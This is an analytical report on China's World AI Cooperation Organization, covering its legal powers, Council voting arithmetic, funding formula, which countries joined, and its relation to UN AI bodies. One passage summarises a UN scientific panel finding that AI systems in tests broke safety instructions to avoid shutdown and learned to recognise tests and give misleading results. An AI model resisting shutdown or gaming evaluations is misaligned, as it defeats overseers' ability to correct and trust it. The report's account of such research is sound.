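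Magliveras thinks WAICO could nevertheless produce "hard law", meaning rules that bind states, by adopting legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but does not identify an article that would allow this. An international organization has the powers its members gave it, expressly or by implication, and a function such as coordinating standards does not normally include the power to impose them. The Council can presumably bind members on internal matters such as the budget, but it would need a clearer power or each member's consent to make binding rules on how members treat AI companies at home.

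Voluntary standards can acquire legal weight because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If WAICO published a standard for testing AI products, its members might argue that it qualified as one. Countries outside WAICO would probably dispute that.

### The World Health Organization's stronger powers

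Members can give a technical organization the power to make rules, as they did with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health. Its constitution gives the World Health Assembly, in which every member has a vote, two rule-making procedures that have no counterpart in the published accounts of WAICO.

The Assembly can adopt a treaty on any subject within WHO's field by a two-thirds vote. Such a treaty binds only the countries that accept it, but every member must decide within 18 months whether to accept and give reasons if it refuses. On 20 May 2025 the Assembly used this power to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as a legally binding instrument for making future pandemics safer and fairer.

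The Assembly can also adopt regulations on certain subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade. These automatically bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. The Assembly adopted the International Health Regulations this way. They require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event on its territory may be an international health emergency. Members must also report each year on what they have done about WHO's recommendations and rules.

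An equivalent power for WAICO might let its Council require members to report serious AI accidents within a day, unless they opted out in time. The known text gives the Council no power close to this. Members can discuss and recommend such a rule, but a government that ignored the recommendation would break no obligation.

WHO's powers are also limited. It cannot enter a country without the government's consent to investigate an outbreak, and it cannot fine a government that reports late. Governments can also adopt a treaty before resolving every dispute about it. Sixteen months after the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, they were still negotiating its system for sharing dangerous viruses and the benefits of research on them, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

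### The Council, the Secretariat and the chair

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. A government that does not want to join could therefore follow the work as an observer, if the Council agreed.

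Neither organ has a reported place for companies, researchers or civil society groups, although private companies build most of the world's leading models. The Council could bring all three into working groups, which would probably do much of the technical work on standards. The choice of experts for these working groups could matter more than the Council's later vote.

Under Article 6, the Council's annual plenary session elects a chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". This wording favours spreading the post among regions but does not prevent a Chinese chair. Magliveras criticises the agreement for giving no further details of the chair's authority, responsibilities or functions. The Council will presumably settle these in its rules of procedure. A chair who can set the agenda and close debates would have much more influence than one who only keeps the list of speakers.

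The Secretariat may be more powerful day to day, because its staff will draft documents, prepare budgets and manage projects between Council meetings. In August, SESEC reported that the organization was still settling its leadership.

### How the Council votes

Article 7 requires at least two-thirds of all members to attend a plenary session before it can take decisions. The Council first tries to reach consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that nobody present formally objects. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

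If all 38 countries that China counted as founding members in November 2026 become bound by the treaty, the two-thirds quorum will be 26. If exactly 26 members attend and all of them vote, the two-thirds needed to pass a proposal is 18 votes, or 47 percent of the membership. If all 38 attend and vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, so 13 countries can block it.

| Members bound by the treaty | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes that block if every member votes |
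|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions further reduce the number of votes needed, because "present and voting" normally excludes members who abstain. If 26 members attend and eight abstain, 12 of the remaining 18 votes are enough.

With the 29 original signatories as members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras calculates 13, but 13 votes out of 20 are 65 percent, just short of the required two-thirds.

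The analysis raises a more serious problem with a very small membership. The treaty takes effect with only three ratifications, so the Council could start work with three members and a quorum of two. Magliveras warns that one vote in favour could then decide a question, which would turn the organization into a bilateral arrangement. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained. If both voted, they would have to agree, since one vote out of two is not a majority. The underlying worry is still sound, because two governments could take decisions in the name of an organization meant for the whole world.

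The small first Council could also have a lasting effect, because it will presumably adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, which are supposed to fill many of the gaps that Magliveras found. Countries that ratify a year later would need consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority to change those rules. A signatory that cares about the chair's powers or the budget therefore has a reason to ratify early.

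### Joining, entry into force and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states, and the agreement sets no conditions such as a minimum standard of AI law, but the Council must approve each application. If the Council could not reach consensus on an applicant and all 38 members voted, 13 of them could keep it out. The EU is not a state, so it could probably take part only as an observer, though its member countries could join.

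Signing the agreement did not make the 29 countries members in the legal sense. Until a signatory ratifies the agreement, it is normally obliged only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. China gives the signatories the status of "founding member", whether or not they have ratified. Only states bound by the treaty will count towards the quorum and vote in the Council.

Article 15 requires three ratifications for the treaty to enter into force. The headline of Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, was therefore legally premature, although the article correctly described the event as a treaty signing. China approved its ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and was the first country to do so. WAICO was moving more slowly than the China-sponsored mediation organization in Hong Kong, whose convention had taken effect within three months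 of its signing.

It is unclear how the countries later added to China's list joined the treaty. SESEC writes that eight countries acceded shortly after the ceremony, and China's count later reached 38. Accession is the usual way to join a treaty that others have already signed. But if accession needs the Council's approval, these countries could not have obtained it, because the Council does not exist until the treaty takes effect. Perhaps they signed while the agreement was still open for signature, or the negotiators made an arrangement for the period before the Council's first meeting.

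A low threshold lets an organization open quickly, but Magliveras thinks WAICO's future would be "in the balance" if membership then failed to grow substantially. Members might start to leave, which Article 17 allows them to do by written notice. Withdrawal takes effect after a year at the earliest, and the departing country must still meet its existing obligations, including any unpaid contributions.

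Magliveras does not discuss how members can amend the agreement, though future members may want to add powers that the organization now lacks. Some founding treaties let a large majority adopt amendments that bind every member, including those that voted against them. Without such a clause, the general law of treaties would apply, and an amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it.

### Who pays

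Under Article 9, WAICO's members pay annual contributions. Governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not restrict or distort the organization's purposes. The article also allows WAICO to keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could provide services for a fee.

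The Council will calculate annual contributions starting from each member's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and each corresponds to a number of units. A country's share of the budget is its units divided by the total for all members. In a hypothetical example, if China had 50 units and the other 37 members averaged three each, China would have 50 of 161 units and pay 31 percent of the budget. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

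Magliveras finds it unclear why the negotiators chose the postal union's contribution classes. One possible reason is that nearly every country already has a class, which avoids an argument over a new scale. The postal classes also spread costs more evenly than the UN scale, under which China pays about a fifth of the regular budget. No G7 country signed the WAICO agreement, so under the UN scale China would probably pay well over half of the organization's budget. A flatter scale would make WAICO look less like a Chinese agency, but poorer members would pay more.

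The published accounts don't include a budget or make clear whether China may pay more than its assessed share. Magliveras presumes that "governments" in the list of donors means non-members' governments. If it also includes members' governments, China could finance most of the work through extra contributions. Even if it doesn't, Chinese companies could donate money or computing power with the Council's approval.

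### What power China has

China has no formal control over the Council. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto, no permanent seat and no extra votes for large contributors, such as the International Monetary Fund gives. China would have one of 38 votes. If 26 members attended a session and all voted, it would need at least 17 allies to carry a decision. Like any member, it can hold up consensus, but if the matter then goes to a vote, it needs partners to block it. In theory, the other members could elect a chair China did not want or set a budget it opposed.

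China's informal influence is much greater. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and the state that prepares a meeting usually writes the first draft of its decisions. China also hosts the headquarters. A host government normally negotiates an agreement with the organization on buildings, legal immunities and visas, and it can most easily provide staff and equipment. Chinese officials and companies will be able to meet the Secretariat much more often than diplomats from a small country, who may visit Shanghai only a few times a year.

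China's funding could reinforce this. If China pays for most of the projects, it can choose which to offer first, and members that benefit will be reluctant to vote against it. The Council can refuse donations, but that is a weak safeguard when its members are also the recipients. WHO has had a similar problem with larger and more varied donors. Its members' regular contributions have long covered only a small part of its budget, and donors have reserved much of the rest for purposes they chose.

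SESEC asks whether the organization's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice, since most of them have limited technical capabilities. A member can vote on a draft standard without having engineers who can judge it or write an alternative. Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and some others do have specialists, and smaller countries could pool theirs. If they do not, China could get the standards it wants by consensus without needing to win a vote.

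## Which countries joined and which stayed out

Before the ceremony in Shanghai, no government had formally announced that it would join the organization, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine governments then signed on one day, and at least eight more signed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
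|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
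| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The names come from SESEC, which counts Russia as Asian. Among the countries that signed late, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica used their ambassadors to China and Vietnam used the diplomat standing in for its ambassador, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ministry writes that these countries signed the agreement, while SESEC writes that they acceded to it. The text was evidently still open for signature, which would explain why China counts the latecomers as founding members.

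China also counts a 38th country. A People's Daily article of 13 August, translated in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), gave the total as 38, as did The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. Neither names the extra country, and its identity remains unclear. China's Foreign Ministry still gave the figure as 38 in November while inviting more countries to join, according to Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Founding membership may be closed, in which case the unchanged figure would not show whether other governments are preparing to join.

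The 37 known signatories are spread very unevenly.

| Group | Signatories | States in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 37 | 193 | 19% |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Central Asia | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| BRICS | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Southeast Asia | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| Africa | 13 | 54 | 24% |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 33 | 15% |
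| Pacific island states | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The 38th country would raise the share of UN members that have joined to 20 percent. China had the most success with governments that already meet regularly in groups it helped to found. Every member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization except India joined, as did every member of BRICS except India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), leaving aside Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is ambiguous.

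The 37 countries have about 3.3 billion people by ordinary population figures, or 40 percent of the world total, and 1.4 billion of those are in China. SESEC relays a more generous Chinese estimate that the countries have nearly half of the world's population and territory.

### Why governments joined

Kazakhstan has been the most specific about what it wants. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the organization's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road programme, according to Caixin Global (2026). The office would bring staff and meetings to Kazakhstan and make it the natural intermediary between Shanghai and the rest of Central Asia. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Tokayev also praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading international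 institution on AI.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, above all wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. This is more than members are known to have promised one another. Caixin Global reports that he also announced a draft national AI strategy and new cybersecurity laws.

Ethiopia's technology ministry gave a vaguer reason, saying that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Zambia had been involved in the project earlier than most, as China's co-chair of the UN group of friends on AI capacity building.

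It is harder to tell from Brazil's and Pakistan's own words why they joined. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports Brazil's signing alongside the aims of joint research and less unequal access. Aaj News' *Pakistan becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body* reports Pakistan's alongside safe and equitable development. These are the organization's aims and would suit almost any member. Both countries had other reasons to accept a Chinese invitation. Brazil works with China in BRICS, and Pakistan relied heavily on Chinese weapons in its last armed conflict with India. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed for his country, which suggests that Indonesia sees the organization mainly as a source of trade and technology.

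Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a commentary on a Hungarian university's blog, gives the best available explanation for why Serbia joined. It points to large Chinese investments in Serbia and the country's role as a European hub for the Belt and Road. The commentary also argues that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" but to sign because they owed China so much for roads and other infrastructure. It offers no evidence of pressure, and debt is a poor predictor of who joined. Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is not among the 37.

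Wanting help with capacity building is probably enough to explain why most members joined. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first. China was offering that help. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presented itself as "speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race and had made progress in Southeast Asia with capacity building.

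Some members also had few alternatives. Belarus, Cuba and Russia all signed on the first day. They gave up little by joining a Chinese-led body, because American AI services are restricted or hard to get in those countries.

### India

India is the most important developing country outside the organization and the only founding member of BRICS not to sign. A joint secretary, a civil servant well below ministerial rank, led its delegation to the Shanghai conference, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026).

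The available explanations for India's decision come from commentators, none of whom quotes an Indian official on it. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, attributes the decision to concern about Chinese influence over critical technology and to poor relations between the two countries. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) sets the advantage of a seat in the discussions against the strategic risk of joining a body led by Beijing. These accounts are plausible, since India has a disputed border with China and would have had to accept a headquarters in Shanghai.

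Ludovika adds that Pakistan's membership deterred India, because Pakistan had used Chinese arms against it. This can't be the whole explanation, since India already sits with China and Pakistan in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Ludovika also attributes India's absence to a preference for following European regulation, but India could have joined and still copied the EU's AI Act.

India also had its own standing in AI diplomacy to protect. In February 2026 it hosted the global AI summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that Britain started in 2023. Having just chaired that summit, India had less need to join China's organization and could present itself as a voice for developing countries. No Indian statement confirms this reasoning, though it fits what the government did.

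India loses little access to Chinese technology by staying out. Indian companies already use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to save money, and some start-ups develop a product on a leading American model before moving it to a Chinese one. They can download the weights without a treaty. The government's plans for Indian models have moved slowly. It set aside 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, or 19 percent. India's World expects China to expand WAICO's work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, in which case India would have to deal with the organization anyway.

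### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Of the countries that stayed out, Thailand came closest to joining. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, attended the opening of the conference with his foreign minister, praised China's role in digital technology and AI, and said Thailand was ready to cooperate, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Caixin Global reports that he spoke about using AI against online fraud and human trafficking and welcomed China into a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Ludovika calls Thailand's absence "somewhat of a mystery", given how close the two governments have become. It may only be a delay, since Vietnam and Brunei also missed the ceremony on 16 July but signed before the end of the month.

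The Philippines has a more obvious reason for staying out. It has long been in confrontation with China in the South China Sea and won an arbitration case over it in 2016, as Ludovika notes. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also have claims there that conflict with China's, and all three signed. Unlike them, the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. Thailand is also an American ally.

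Singapore has tied its technology policy more openly to the United States. It was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping. The fourth Southeast Asian country missing from the list is Timor-Leste, one of the region's poorest.

In the Gulf, only Oman signed. The richer monarchies want to build large data centres and need Washington's permission to buy the advanced American chips to fill them. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions for the UAE after the UAE's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Joining the Chinese-led WAICO could have put such permission at risk, and Iran's signature on 31 July made WAICO's membership less attractive. Saudi Arabia instead joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence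 (GPAI), which the G7 launched and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, hosts. Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future* connects that decision with the kingdom's plans for its own AI industry. The link between chips and WAICO is an inference from these circumstances, and the Gulf governments have not stated it themselves.

### The rich democracies

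No G7 or EU country signed, and neither did South Korea, Australia or New Zealand. India's World expects no Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join.

Legal writers have attributed the absence of the EU and the United States to their approaches to regulation. Magliveras (2026) thinks the EU will never be interested because it already has binding rules in the AI Act. Ludovika says the European approach is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO's, and attributes the American absence to the Trump administration's hostility to regulating AI. But both arguments depend on WAICO regulating AI. As far as is known, members remain free to make their own rules, so European governments could join and keep the AI Act, and the United States could join without passing any AI law.

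Politics better explains the absences. The American plan of July 2025 aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so the United States was unlikely to join a new one headquartered in China. European governments would have had to work with Russia and Belarus during the war in Ukraine, in an organization whose published aims do not mention human rights. Magliveras also doubts that China was trying to recruit Western states, and sees the project as directed at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America.

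Serbia and Georgia, both members of the Council of Europe, did join. Georgia was also among the first countries to sign the Council's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, so its government evidently saw no conflict between that convention and the new organization's treaty.

### The claim to represent the Global South

Xi told the conference that China had founded the organization to "answer the call of the Global South". The membership partly supports this claim. Thirty-three of the known signatories, all except Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, are usually counted as developing countries. They include China and the fairly rich oil states of Brunei and Oman. WAICO therefore has more developing members than Pax Silica, which had 25 signatories in total by August.

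Roughly three-quarters of the world's 130 or so developing countries have not signed. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh and Mexico are all missing from the known list, although one of the four other than India could be the unidentified 38th member. The 32 developing signatories other than China have about 1.7 billion people in total, compared with nearly 1.5 billion in India alone.

Governments were also much more willing to support China's ideas than to join its organization. China had 143 co-sponsors for its UN resolution on capacity building in 2024, and WAICO has attracted little more than a quarter of that number. The Shanghai conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). As many as 73 countries may therefore have sent officials to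 the conference without signing the treaty.

The claim is weakest in Africa, where most states stayed out even though China has spent two decades building roads, ports and telephone networks. Ludovika found the first day's ten African signatures surprisingly few and read them as a sign of caution. Three more African states signed within two weeks, leaving 41 of the continent's 54 outside. In Latin America, the first signatories were Brazil and three left-wing governments long hostile to the United States.

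Governments that have not signed have not necessarily rejected WAICO, and they had little reason to hurry. China promised its 5,000 training places to developing countries in general. It also plans AI cooperation centres with the African Union, the Arab League and the Latin American group CELAC, most of whose members have not joined WAICO. A ministry in Ghana or Peru can reasonably wait to see what membership adds before agreeing to pay an annual contribution.

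UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN has a stronger claim than WAICO to offering one. Its Global Dialogue in Geneva, held ten days before the signing, brought together all 193 member states, which Tanner and colleagues call a first for an international AI forum. WAICO represents a substantial minority of developing countries and is strongest in Central and Southeast Asia. China can fairly say that it responded to a need many developing countries share, but not yet that it speaks for most of them.

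### Countries in both camps

Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a government working with both sides. It joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed a related American-led statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*, the statement covers private investment, computing power, critical minerals, energy and data centres. On 16 July, Madiyev signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai.

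Few of the countries whose membership is clear joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Next Web names the seven founders of Pax Silica, and Tanner and colleagues name the ten partners that joined in June. Of those 17, only Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement. Latin America was split. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June, and none of them is on the WAICO list. The Next Web stresses that the two memberships overlap but does not say how many countries are in both. The AI Opportunity statement has 35 signatories, so its overlap with WAICO may be larger.

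Looser ties to Western groups are more common. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI. SESEC considers WAICO a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. Brazil and Kenya were guests at the G7 summit in Evian and signed the Chinese treaty a month later. Egypt, India and South Korea were also guests but did not sign.

Countries have been able to combine memberships because joining has required little of them. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and the known text of the WAICO agreement does not forbid members from joining other groups or buying American technology. India's World expects most countries to choose between Chinese and American offers case by case, weighing cost, capability and security. That would suit the many governments that signed neither agreement, since they can use Chinese open models and buy American services at the same time.

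The United States may try to make this harder. By mid-August the State Department had drafted, but not sent, a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement against "duplicative initiatives". The draft names neither China nor WAICO. Kazakhstan would be among the countries most exposed to such pressure, because it has asked China for a regional office while seeking American investment in its minerals and data centres.

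## Does the organization strengthen or divide global AI governance?

Others shared Washington's worry about duplicate AI bodies. Participants at a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July were concerned that regions were governing AI in increasingly different ways, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a review by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes free expression and privacy online. The meeting took place shortly before 29 countries signed the WAICO treaty. By then the UN had two AI bodies of its own, and both had just produced their first results.

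### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country. The United States and China have two each. The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups for one or two days a year. Its subjects include safety, capacity building, human rights and the compatibility of national rules. Like WAICO, the panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI.

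In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was improving faster than methods of managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems were also getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results in them. There was no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said in a press release from the UN (2026) that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

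According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel made no recommendations because its co-chairs thought doing so would politicize its evidence.

The Dialogue was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level through a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that the governments did not negotiate. In the outline published by the UN, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development and on the need to close gaps in computing and skills, protect human rights and especially children, and cooperate.

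Neither UN body can make rules. Magliveras notes that none of the UN's current initiatives can lead to binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The Assembly called the Dialogue annual but scheduled only two sessions, the second in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that session have the slightly more ambitious task of consulting governments on a common understanding of priorities for international AI governance.

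### China's case for a separate organization

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to help the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the treaty describes an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. On 17 July, Wang Yi told Guterres that WAICO's three main purposes were to promote AI that benefits people, help the Global South keep up, and support the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI", according to the ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026).

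In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments to recognize the UN's "important role" and agree on a global framework for AI "at an early date". He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a solo by one country. He also warned against "new historical injustice", meaning that poor countries might miss out on AI as they had on earlier technologies.

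China went further in the statement it issued as chair of the Shanghai conference, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese news site Jiemian published in full. In it, China supports the panel and the Dialogue by name and asks governments to pay attention to "the fragmentation of global AI governance", which also worries WAICO's critics.

China has not explained how the two sets of institutions would divide the work. A reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked about this the day after the signing. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China was committed to advancing AI governance "under the UN framework" and listed the UN resolution and agreements it supports (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He did not say which tasks WAICO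 would leave to the UN.

The practical case for a separate body is better than Lin's answer. A government that needs help with AI gets little from a two-day meeting. WAICO is supposed to have a permanent secretariat and regular member contributions, whereas the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing resources and appealed for donations. WAICO would also give poorer states a vote on a budget and a programme. None of its known signatories belongs to the G7 or the OECD, where richer countries have done much of their work on AI principles. Magliveras thinks that AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. Since it has not, he is not surprised that newcomers "will try to usurp" the role.

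### What Guterres's visit meant

Guterres attended both the signing and the conference. In his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success". He mentioned WAICO only once, calling it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

Xinhua quoted that remark and followed it with Guterres's line that every nation needs a seat at the table. It left out his next sentence, without which a reader could easily conclude that he meant a seat in WAICO. In that sentence, he said that the table "has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". He had said much the same when he opened the Dialogue eleven days earlier, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

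He also promoted two UN projects that overlap with WAICO's plans for capacity building. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to help developing countries with AI, and he was about to make recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Duplication is therefore most likely in training. A donor with money for only one programme may have to choose between the UN's and WAICO's, unless the two organizations agree to share the work.

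According to China's account of their private meeting, Guterres told Wang that the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role", but he made no such promise in his speech.

Guterres's attendance was still valuable to China. It suggests that he thought the UN could work with WAICO, and it makes the organization harder to dismiss as a Chinese front. But it does not make WAICO part of the UN. A Secretary-General cannot commit the member states, and to become a specialized agency like the World Health Organization, WAICO would need an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, approved by the General Assembly. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how closely the UN Secretariat works with WAICO.

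### Whether a second forum would weaken the rules

Diplomats say a government is forum shopping when it takes a question to the body most likely to give the answer it wants. If governments at the UN began to agree that companies should test models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, a government that disliked the idea could reply, perhaps sincerely, that it was already cooperating by following milder guidance from WAICO. That would reduce the pressure on it to accept the stronger rule.

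The UN so far has no stronger rule that countries could use WAICO to avoid. WAICO has no known power to impose rules on its members either, so the UN and WAICO are about equally weak here. Many overlapping bodies also existed before China added WAICO. Two weeks before the signing, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission. It has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, and its priority, much like WAICO's, is to narrow the digital divide.

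Magliveras thinks WAICO could come to shape the UN's work. He argues that the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of the Dialogue if it produced binding rules, and that WAICO's work would surely be one of the main sources for the UN's scientific panel if the panel had to draft a legal instrument on AI. Both conditions are unlikely to be met. WAICO would need powers that no one has yet identified in its treaty, and the General Assembly would have to change the panel's mandate, which does not allow it to prescribe policy.

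It is more plausible that WAICO's members will vote together. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia, CEIAS research fellow Veronika Blablová expects the organization to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The founding members could not pass anything alone, since they have less than a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly and a majority takes 97 if every country votes. But they could bring a common draft to the consultations for the second Dialogue, and few other groups of developing countries will have one.

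Others worry more about a split into two blocs. On 23 July the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels held a closed discussion of the summer's summits, which Tanner and colleagues report without naming the speakers. Several participants saw a risk that WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica would together encourage people to treat AI governance as a contest between two sides. One said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor, rather than try to create new frameworks.

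WAICO could work within a system coordinated by the UN. Its treaty lists "convergence" with the UN process among the organization's functions, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the Dialogue is meant to connect existing initiatives. But the UN has no authority over WAICO or Pax Silica, so coordination would depend on their willingness to cooperate. The Brookings–CEPS participants agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of success. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated to some degree on a specific problem.

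### State control and individual rights

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, told CEIAS that China's idea of multilateralism rests on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to govern digital technology on its territory. In practice, Caster argues, this means deferring to governments that control information. WAICO could spread the idea without replacing any existing institution. It could train officials, convene governments and sponsor research until China's approach looked normal, and its members could then promote that approach in more influential bodies. Caster says that within the UN, China already favors processes in which governments make the decisions over those that give civil society and companies a larger role.

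The Shanghai texts give Caster some support. Neither Xi's speech nor the chair's statement contains the phrase "human rights", and the statement lists respect for "the sovereignty of countries" among WAICO's principles. The Assembly, by contrast, put human rights on the Dialogue's agenda, and Guterres said in Shanghai that "human rights must be protected".

China's answer is that countries have different values and none should impose its own on the rest. Xi said AI must not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures. That week China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also published an initiative on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with a section on respecting different models of governance. Johanna Costigan describes the initiative in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments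 from Stanford University. She thinks such language has influence in countries without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world. For their governments, it is a promise of help with AI without demands about domestic law.

Beijing's promise to respect cultures has a limit. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages so that it depends less on Chinese data and models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this effort.

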